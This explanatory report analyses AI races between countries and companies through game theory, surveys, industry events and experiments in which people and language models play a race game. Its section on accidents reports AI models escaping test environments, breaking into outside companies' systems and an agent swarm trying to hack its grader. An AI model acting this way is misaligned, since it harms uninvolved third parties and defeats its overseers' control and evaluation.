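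The answers depended on the good. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that collects such surveys, quotes Solnick and Hemenway's finding that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time was the least. Respondents also cared more about position when choosing for their child than for themselves. A second survey by the same researchers, published in 2005, found that people cared more about position for public goods, such as neighbourhood playgrounds, than for private ones, and that health and safety were among the least positional goods. In Sweden, another team found that cars were highly positional but car safety was not. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated Solnick and Hemenway's approach in France and got mostly consistent results.

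These choices were hypothetical and did not involve countries, and people who say they would give up $50,000 to be ahead might not do it. But if the pattern carries over to AI, Frank's condition for avoiding an arms race would fail in a way that favours capability over safety, because a nation's standing is something its citizens share, like a playground, while safety is what people are least inclined to compare.

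Governments may care about relative position too. In *The Price of Prestige*, Gilady argues that countries, like people, buy some expensive things because they are expensive. If a government funds a vast AI programme partly to show that its country can afford one, a higher price might not discourage it.

### The quarrel over relative gains

Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1980s about "relative gains", meaning gains measured against a rival's. Liberal institutionalists, who think international institutions help states cooperate, assumed that a state mainly cares about its own gains. Realists, who stress that no authority stands above states to protect them, replied that a state will turn down even a deal that benefits it if its partner would gain more.

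Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) made the realist case against the institutionalists and put the idea into a formula:

*U = V − k(W − V)*

Here V is a state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and U is how much the state values the result overall. The weight k measures how much the state minds the gap between the two payoffs. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own payoff. Grieco thought k was always above zero, but small between close allies and large between states near war.

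Suppose a trade deal would give country A a gain of 3 and country B a gain of 5, and both would gain 0 without it. If k, the weight A puts on the gap between B's gain and its own, is 1, A values the deal at 3 − 1 × (5 − 3) = 1 and accepts. If k is 2, A values it at 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1 and refuses, even though the deal would make it richer.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but showed that the effect weakens with more than two. In the example, there could also be a country C that is as much A's rival as B is but is not part of the deal. If A compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals, that average is (5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2.5, which is less than A's own 3. With k still at 2, A values the deal at 3 − 2 × (2.5 − 3) = 4, more than if it didn't care about rank, because it gains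 more relative to C than it loses relative to B.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Robert Powell (1991) questioned where k comes from. In his model, states care only about their own gains, but a state that gets ahead may be able to use its advantage in a war. Suppose that B's extra 2 would give it a 40 percent chance of later taking something worth 10 from A. The deal then gives A a gain of 3 but an expected loss of 4, so A refuses even though it doesn't care about rank. If war would do B so much harm that B would never start one, the same advantage is harmless and A accepts. On this view, states worry about relative gains because a rival could use them in a war, and they should worry less as that danger fades.

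The three scholars answered each other in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Grieco objected that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his assumptions, and that Powell had left out other reasons why states care about a gap in gains. Snidal responded with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the assumptions Grieco criticized.

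Snidal's reply is only partly reassuring about AI, whoever was right about the proof, because the United States and China are so far ahead of other countries that their contest is close to the two-state case, where he agrees that relative gains do harm. Powell's reply is more relevant. If a lead in AI would let one country disarm the other, each has good reason to worry about the gap, even if its ambitions are modest. If nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, much of that reason disappears, and what remains is closer to a concern about prestige.

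Absolute and relative gains may also be impossible to separate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) describes a dispute between India and China in which keeping the status quo was a relative loss for India, since China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. When countries divide a fixed good, their gains are always relative, whatever they care about. This applies to territory and first place, but not to the risk of a catastrophe, which both countries can reduce at once.

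### What a weight on rank does to the race

The RAND race with g = 2 and c = 5 was a stag hunt in which a country that raced alone got 3 and its rival got −1. Grieco's formula shows how a concern for rank changes that game.

If both countries make the same choice, there is no gap and the formula changes nothing. If one races alone, the gap between them is 3 − (−1) = 4. The racer therefore values the result at 3 + 4k, and its rival values it at −1 − 4k. The table shows one country's payoffs, with the chance of the rival holding back that would justify doing the same:

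| Weight on rank (k) | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race | Trust needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **0** | 6 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 40% |
| **0.25** | 6 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 60% |
| **0.5** | 6 | 5 | −3 | 1 | 80% |
| **0.75** | 6 | 6 | −4 | 1 | 100% |
| **1** | 6 | 7 | −5 | 1 | No level is enough |

Above 0.75 the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. In general, the gap when one country races alone is 2g, because racing adds g to its payoff and takes g from its rival's. A weight of k on that gap adds 2kg to the gain from racing alone, so mutual restraint is stable only if

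*c > (1 + 2k) × g.*

With g at 2 and k at 1, the right-hand side is 6, which exceeds the loss of 5 from a catastrophe. The technology and the danger are unchanged, but the countries will now race even if each is certain that the other would stop. Caring about rank can therefore recreate a race that the material stakes alone would not produce.

In the example, a country that races alone lowers its own payoff from 6 to 3 and its rival's from 6 to −1. At a weight of 0.75, it is just willing to lose 3 so that its rival loses 7. That takes a fair amount of spite or fear, and many governments may not have that much. At a weight of 0.5, restraint remains possible, but a government that sees a 70 percent chance of its rival holding back will still race. It would have held back if it had ignored rank.

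Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less when the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and the formula gives the same result if the danger is large enough. With c at 20, the weight on rank would have to exceed 4.5 before mutual restraint broke down. A little rivalry over rank can end mutual restraint when the shared danger is only somewhat larger than the gain from racing.

One country that cares enough about rank can start a race. If country 1 puts a weight of 1 on rank and country 2 puts none, country 1 will race whatever country 2 does, so country 2 will race too. Country 2 will also race if it merely believes that country 1 cares that much about rank.

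Even so, the game isn't zero-sum at any weight in the table, because both countries still prefer the 6 they each get when both hold back to the 1 they each get when both race. A treaty that both could verify and enforce would be worth as much to two governments that care about rank as to two that don't. It would be worthless only to governments that cared about nothing except the gap between their payoffs, which is 0 whether both hold back or both race.

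If g in the formula already includes the military value of getting ahead, raising k because a lead would be militarily useful counts that value twice. Someone who accepts Powell's account should put the danger of attack in g and use k only for any remaining concern about rank, which could be small.

### Who is ahead depends on what one measures

Rank in AI is worth fighting over only if people can tell who holds it, which is hard. According to Digital Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that the performance gap between the United States and China has almost disappeared, with the top place on benchmarks alternating between the two countries' models. The United States leads in capital, infrastructure and AI chips, while China leads in patents, papers and autonomous robot development. South Korea has the most patent applications per person.

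Other analysts describe China as some months behind, which can be true even when the gap in benchmark scores is small. On a nearly solved test, two models may score 96 and 97 percent even though one company reached that level half a year before the other. Both measures are correct, but the one-point gap looks like a tie and the six-month lag looks like a clear lead.

Any single ranking of countries has to combine such measures, and the result can depend on the weights. Suppose one country scores 90 for investment and 50 for research, and another scores 50 and 80. With equal weights, the first country ranks higher, 70 to 65. If research counts for 60 percent, the second ranks higher, 68 to 66. Counting per person instead of in total can change the order even more, usually in favour of small countries.

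Ordinary people's views of who leads are further still from a consensus. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults, which Pew published in July:

| Which country is more advanced in developing AI? | US adults | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **China** | 36% | 30% | 43% |
| **About equal** | 18% | 20% | 16% |
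| **United States** | 12% | 17% | 9% |
| **Not sure** | 33% | 33% | 32% |

The party columns include people who only lean towards a party. Three times as many Americans thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was. On the day the results came out, President Trump told an audience in Washington, "We're leading China" (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*).

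The survey doesn't show why so many people chose China. They may have been thinking of robots or factories rather than chatbots, and the difference between the parties suggests that feelings about the country's direction played some part. Using chatbots seems to make people less unsure who is ahead, but no less likely to choose China. Pew Research Center found that 28 percent of people who use AI chatbots were unsure, compared with 38 percent of those who don't, while 36 percent of each group named China.

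People outside the United States also have this impression. A global poll described in *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) found that China was overtaking the United States as the perceived leader in AI in much of the world, including in important American allies.

If governments want a lead in AI for its military or economic uses, it hardly matters who others think is ahead, because a chip works equally well whatever people think of its maker. But prestige consists of other people's opinions. A government that wanted prestige could be ahead on every measure and still feel that it had to race, because its allies or its own voters thought it was losing.

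### Whether several countries can each be first

AI can be measured in many ways, so several countries could each rank first in something. The United States might lead in chips and China in robots, while South Korea leads in patents per person. In Roberts and Davidai's experiments, reassuring Americans that their country was ahead softened their view of China. With separate rankings, one could honestly reassure both countries, as long as each statement named the field.

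How much this helps depends on whether the countries value the fields differently. Suppose country 1 values first place in AI models at 8 and first place in robots at 2, while country 2 values them the other way round. If each leads in the field it prefers, each gets 8. If each has an even chance of leading in either field, each can expect 5. Specialising makes both better off, so the contest for rank is no longer zero-sum.

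But if both countries value leading in models at 8 and leading in robots at 2, the total is 10 however they divide the fields, and the country that gets robots knows it has the less valuable one. This may be closer to the truth for the most advanced AI, especially if a country expects that AI to improve everything else, including robots. A country that comes second in developing superintelligence is unlikely to feel that leading in patents makes up for it.

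More rankings may also make each first place less valuable. According to Tyssedal, Hirsch observed that some goods satisfy people only because others lack them, so increasing the supply spoils them. If a school gives every pupil a prize for something, pupils soon care about only one or two of the prizes. Governments might likewise settle on the ranking they think matters most and ignore the rest.

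The contest may also have no final ranking. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Max Scott contrasts AI with the space race, where reaching orbit or landing on the Moon gave the public a clear result. AI keeps improving without a definite endpoint, so it is harder to declare a winner, and a lead may not last. This should make losing less frightening, since the country in second place can try again with the next model. It also means that first place is never secure. The Apollo programme could wind down after the Moon landings, but in AI both the leading country and any country that wants to overtake it have to keep spending.

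## Competition for customers among AI companies

The market shares of all the companies selling AI add up to 100 percent, so one company's share can rise only if the others' combined share falls. But companies pay their staff and investors out of revenue and profit, neither of which has a fixed total.

### A smaller share and a larger profit

According to leaked figures in 鲍's *AI泡沫破了吗？* ("Has the AI Bubble Burst?", an article on a Chinese financial news site), Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The direct cost of serving customers took 15 percent of this, and other costs took 74 percent, or about $12.4 billion, leaving 11 percent. Much of the $12.4 billion presumably went on developing new models. These are "adjusted" figures, which usually leave some costs out. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow (2026) argues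 that AI companies' claims of profit depend on a special meaning of the word.

Imagine two companies, A and B, with the same margins. Each has 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month, which is what subscribers paid for OpenAI's personal agents in December 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Serving a subscriber costs $3 a month, and each company spends $740 million a month on everything else, which for simplicity is all development. Each therefore makes 50 million × $17 − $740 million = $110 million a month. The table shows what could happen next:

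| | Subscribers (A, B) | Market share (A, B) | Monthly profit (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **At first** | 50m, 50m | 50%, 50% | $110m, $110m |
| **A's better model enlarges the market** | 90m, 60m | 60%, 40% | $790m, $280m |
| **Both spend $60m more on development** | 50m, 50m | 50%, 50% | $50m, $50m |
| **An accident drives away a tenth of subscribers** | 45m, 45m | 50%, 50% | $25m, $25m |

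When A's better model enlarges the market, B loses ten points of market share but more than doubles its profit. In the other rows, market shares stay the same, but profits fall by more than half when both companies spend more and by more than three quarters after the accident.

Competition for customers would be constant-sum if the market had stopped growing and prices and costs were fixed. If company A then won 10 million subscribers from company B, A would gain $170 million a month and B would lose the same amount. An executive who thinks of AI this way is assuming a mature market, but the AI market was not mature in 2026.

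### Customers taken, customers added and knowledge passed on

In the example, A's better model takes 10 million of B's subscribers, which costs B $170 million a month. It also shows people what AI is good for, and 20 million newcomers choose B, which brings in $340 million. Suppose B also learns from A's methods and saves $50 million on development. B's monthly profit is then

*$110m − $170m + $340m + $50m = $330m.*

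With other numbers the total could easily be negative, so it matters how large each effect really is.

Customers can quickly switch from one AI company to another. Doctorow describes OpenAI's best customers moving to Anthropic almost overnight after a major update to its model Claude. That is surely an exaggeration, but the AI gadget makers he questioned at a trade show all said they could change chatbot providers with a click.

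The market also appears to be growing. According to the leaked figures, Anthropic's existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. Some of that money may have come from rivals, but such a large increase would be hard to explain if total spending were fixed.

Knowledge passes between companies whether or not they want it to, partly through distillation. Doctorow cites a report that open Chinese models were only four months behind the American leaders. Companies also publish some of their methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says that rivals can adopt the safety techniques his company publishes. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

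Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes, in effect, that a rival's progress always hurts a firm more than it helps. That seems reasonable for two companies with chatbots of similar quality. It is less obvious for companies that sell to different customers, which also have less reason to race each other.

### Accidents that rivals pay for

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. An article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first safety incident he had felt viscerally. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries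 that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

Other companies had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report comparable break-ins by Meta's and Google's models.

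Hugging Face suffered direct harm from a test it had no part in. Regulation can spread the harm to other companies. Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by August the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. Such a rule would delay careful companies along with careless ones, though the accidents may not have prompted the plan.

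Customers who can't tell one company's AI from another's may also stop trusting all of it. Anthropic's sales show little sign of this, even though the leaked revenue figure covers the months when the accidents became public. A more harmful accident might change that.

Each company has too little reason to prevent accidents because its rivals share the cost. In the table, the accident costs A and B $85 million a month each. Suppose A could prevent it with certainty by spending $100 million a month. A would not spend the money because it would save only $85 million, although the two companies together would save $170 million.

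Even so, OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. A company can make pauses this short on its own because a rival gains little in that time.

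### When safety sells

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early account of this problem, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, even if all of them would be better off investing more. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the passage that calls the race to the bottom on safety "a collective action problem".

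Safety can also win customers, mainly when it protects the customer and the customer can see it. A business will avoid a coding agent that deletes its files, but it has much less reason to pay for protecting strangers. Suppose a precaution costs $1 per subscriber per month and prevents $0.30 of expected harm to the subscriber and $3 to everyone else. The precaution prevents $3.30 of expected harm for $1, but a company that raises its price by $1 to pay for it will lose subscribers to one that doesn't.

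Amodei thinks companies can nonetheless compete to be safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic competes for staff as well as customers, and many recruits join because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it afterwards. This is plausible, since a few hundred researchers are hard to replace and many of them care about strangers. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and he admits that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

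By 2026 many of those researchers thought that such pressure was not enough. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter saying that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, in case automated AI research ran out of control, but did not ask for a pause itself. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his opposition the same day. Fudenberg and Koh put the number of signatures at more than 1,300 by September.

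### The September call and what followed

Amodei's essay of September 12 went further and called for slowing down now. He cited the accident at Hugging Face and a sharp acceleration in AI development since about the summer, as AI increasingly helped to build its successors. He wanted companies to have enough time to make each model safe, but did not propose that they stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

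His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, as some banks do for their regulators. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify.

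Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and spoke of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive. He wrote in November that the accord recommended steps similar to his use of outside evaluators, who had by then started work at Anthropic. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators,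 limit how fast AI could improve itself, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

By December, the first step had begun, at least at Anthropic. The second step had produced an accord that did not require anyone to slow down.

### Who would profit from a slowdown

Suppose A and B agree to cut their development spending by $100 million a month each, and neither loses any subscribers. Each company's monthly profit rises from $110 million to $210 million. If only one made the cut, it would risk falling behind and losing subscribers to the other.

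Doctorow thinks the real purpose of the call is to let AI companies stop a race they want to escape, in which every new model forces rivals to build a better one. He recalls that large technology companies once secretly agreed not to poach each other's engineers. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also sees commercial motives. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call may be sincere but thinks extra time would help the leading companies strategically.

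Others object to letting AI companies set the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and asks whether the industry should police itself. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* attacks Amodei's proposals for safety testing, comparing them to letting makers of patented drugs write the approval rules for generics.

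The example shows that the critics are right about the incentive. But we can't infer from the incentive whether the danger is real, because an agreement can both raise profits and prevent an accident. Doctorow dismisses the danger as hype about a "word-guessing program", which is hard to reconcile with what happened at Hugging Face. The critics disagree about the motive. Karpf worries about a company that is ahead, while some of the sceptics in the Chinese article suspect companies that have lost their lead of trying to change the rules.

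Looking at what a proposal restricts helps identify which AI companies it would burden most. A limit on the pace of development that applies only to the most advanced models would mostly restrict the companies that asked for it, while expensive tests for every new model, or limits on open models, would mostly burden their smaller competitors.

### Agreements that competition law forbids

Binding promises would get two players out of a prisoner's dilemma, but they may be illegal if the players are American companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead thinks a court could well treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

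AI companies that agree to limit competition may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. An association of engineers once argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company that wrongly counted on this could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damages.

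A company can pause alone without much legal risk, but that achieves little. Commitment, notification, inspection and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause credible, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove an illegal agreement.

On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the public exchange after Amodei's essay amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite the July letter as evidence. They object only to the "shortcut" of slowing down together. They accept a company slowing down by its own decision, which in the earlier games is the form of restraint a company has most reason to avoid.

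Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies could begin without one. Felstead suggests that the authorities could issue guidance on safety agreements, but the cleanest solution would be a law requiring companies to stop at defined levels of danger, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A law would also answer part of Karpf's objection, since Congress would set the pace instead of Amodei.

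### Companies that do not join

If only some companies slowed down, the others could also take the lead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump resisted slowing down because China might gain. Amodei had earlier called a substantial slowdown untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would keep going.

If the leading companies slowed to half speed while a follower four months behind continued at full speed, the follower would catch up after eight months. By then the leaders would have gained only four months for safety work, far less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

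This assumes that the follower can maintain its pace on its own. A company that depends on copying the leaders' models would slow down when the leaders did, and it could never overtake them by copying alone. Nobody outside the follower companies knows how much of their progress depends on copying, so the eight months is best treated as the pessimistic case.

Governments could also ban models from companies that refuse to slow down. That would protect the revenue of the companies that do slow down, but Doctorow already suspects that a ban on Chinese open models is part of what the American companies want.

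## Experiments in which people and language models run an AI race

The models of racing described so far assume that players work out their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had real people play an AI race for money. They recruited players online, matched them in pairs, and told each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy". 340 people finished.

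In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Each company also earned 1 point per round if both chose safe development and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe company earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

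Unsafe choices could cost the winner everything it had earned in the race. For a winner that had always chosen unsafe, the chance of this "setback" was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on which group the players were in. A winner that had chosen unsafe half the time faced half that risk. The rules imply these expected points for a company in a race of nine rounds, the average length:

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
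| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Both always safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Both always unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **Unsafe once, against a rival that is always safe** | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Companies are tempted to make unsafe choices at every level of maximum risk. When the maximum is 10 percent, two companies that both race do slightly better than two that are both careful. When it is 90 percent, racing together is nearly worthless, but a company that makes a single unsafe choice against a careful rival still wins the whole prize at only a 10 percent risk.

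From the second round on, people chose the unsafe option 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and found no difference between them. They added the 10 percent group later. Its higher rate of unsafe choices was not significantly different after they allowed for nationality and other characteristics; 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent of players in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. Players' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

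The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen unsafe in the previous round. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe more often when both companies had been safe in the previous round, but this result only just reached statistical significance, and only in one version of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimates point in the opposite direction. The researchers had not preregistered any of these patterns as hypotheses.

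### The same race run by language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with a copy of the same model running each company. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe 56 percent of the time. The figure was 17 percent for GPT-5 nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5 and 54 for GPT-5.4 nano, and between 73 and 83 for three Gemini models. For five of the models, the paper breaks the rate down by maximum risk:

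| Unsafe choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| **GPT-5.4 nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The phrase "extreme policies" in the paper's subtitle partly means that some models were far more cautious or reckless than the average person, but mostly that each model played in much the same way every time. Individual people ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe. Pham and colleagues sorted the human games into four types, one of which began cautiously. Games of that type made up 39 percent of people's games, 99 percent of GPT-5 nano's and at most 2 percent of any Gemini model's. GPT-5.4 nano, whose average was closest to the human average, was also the only model with games of all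 four types.

Claude Opus 5 was extreme in a different way. It chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its average of 33 percent unsafe choices suggests that it also chose safe at 60 percent. If both companies must make the same choice, this policy is better for the pair at every level of risk, as the table of expected points shows, so an extreme policy is not necessarily a bad one. The pattern also somewhat resembles the prediction of an evolutionary model of the game, in which players copy successful strategies. That model predicts 99 percent unsafe choices at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. People's choices changed much less sharply with risk.

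Changing one sentence in the prompt, which described the executive's attitude to risk, from the most cautious version to the most daring raised unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, those who had chosen the safest gambles and those who had chosen the riskiest differed by only about five points in their unsafe choices. The description works as an instruction, so a developer could make most of these models look careful or reckless by changing it. Pham and colleagues also wrote descriptions of executives who believed that rival companies could gain only at each other's expense, which would have directly tested a zero-sum belief, but they report results only for the descriptions of risk.

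In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5 nano chose the unsafe option 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 nano had chosen it 54 percent of the time with two companies, but the increase may not be due to the number of companies. The larger races also had different payoffs and longer prompts, and there was no matching two-company race to compare them with.

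Five of the seven models come from their makers' smaller and cheaper ranges, so the word "frontier" in the subtitle is an overstatement. It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly only in another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The larger models would probably do much better, but we can't prove that from their choices alone.

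### A danger that only the winner faces

In this game, losing the race protects a company from risk. If the maximum risk is 90 percent and a rival chooses unsafe in each of nine rounds, a company that does the same ties for first place and has an expected score of 7 points. If it chooses safe once, it finishes half a step behind and misses the prize, but keeps 16.6 points with no risk.

A shared catastrophe would remove that protection. If the rival's setback wiped out both companies, the expected score of the one that stayed behind would fall from 16.6 points to 1.7. The experiment is therefore closer to two firms gambling with their own money than to the races in which every competitor bears *c*. It doesn't show whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that hits everyone, or whether they would stop holding back once a rival had exposed them to it. Fernández Domingos and Han list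 the private risk among their study's limitations.

The players could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk, but they couldn't talk or make a deal. Everyone read the same description, which used the words "race" and "supremacy" and labelled the choices SAFE and UNSAFE, so the results don't show how much this wording affected their choices.

### Changing the words and keeping the payoffs

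Other researchers have varied the wording of games given to language models, much as psychologists did with the Wall Street and Community Games. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), one version of a prisoner's dilemma offers the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect". Another version has the same points, but the player chooses whether to cooperate fairly or to "Exploit the other person for personal gain".

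In a 2024 study described in *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025), GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the story around a game, while GPT-4 mostly followed the game's structure. For their own experiment, Robinson and Burden had a model write thousands of stories with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o cooperated 72 percent of the time when the other party was an ally and 44 percent when it was an enemy. For Llama 3.3, the figures were 54 and 40 percent. The stories did not state the payoffs, so the models may have reasonably guessed that betraying an enemy has milder consequences. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates, from older published results rather than new games, that describing a game as sharing between friends instead of as business raises cooperation by 31 points.

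Describing a game in cooperative terms does not always make models more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), presenting a public goods game as a "community project" left Llama 3.3's contributions at about 94 percent, but reduced the share of free riders among copies of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, from 69 to 46 percent.

The names used in a game sometimes seem to affect a language model's choices more than the story around it. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger Llama and Qwen models cooperated almost every time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even after the researchers changed the framing or the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square", the models played a noisy mixture of the two. A smaller Llama model went from 2 to 100 percent cooperation when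 the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task instead of a named prisoner's dilemma. It had apparently learned the expected move in a famous game without working out the payoffs.

The layout of a prompt can affect a model's choices as much as its wording. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told models to be strategic and maximise their payoff, using a paragraph, a list or a table. The format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 76 points and another model's by 1. This makes label effects harder to interpret in models than in people. A name like "Community Game" gives a person information about the other players, but a model may also respond to formatting that carries no such information.

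The largest of these experiments, *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is also the closest to the subject of AI races. It tested 15 models on 1,535 stories based on a catalogue of AI risks, each with the structure of a simple game. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, the models cooperated 47 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected 91 percent of the time. Adding numbers to the stories also made most models more self-interested. Some of this may be sensible, since a story about autonomous weapons includes civilians, whom a table of two players' payoffs leaves out.

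The averages hide large differences between models:

| Cooperation in the stories | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98% | 70% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 85% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Flash came closest to what game theory predicts. It defected in the game where defecting is always better for a selfish player, and usually cooperated in the stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the players trust each other to do the same. GPT-5.2 did the reverse, cooperating more often in the first game than in the stag hunt. Grok 4.1 Fast mostly defected even in the stag hunt, which is the mistake that matters most if an AI race is a stag hunt.

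### Whether models assume a fixed pie

A negotiator who assumes a fixed pie misses trades that would help both sides. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the largest possible joint gain negotiators captured when bargaining over a job offer with several terms. Twenty-three pairs of business students, who had just taken a negotiation course, captured 87 percent on average. When two copies of the same model negotiated, GPT-5 captured 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 80 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75 percent.

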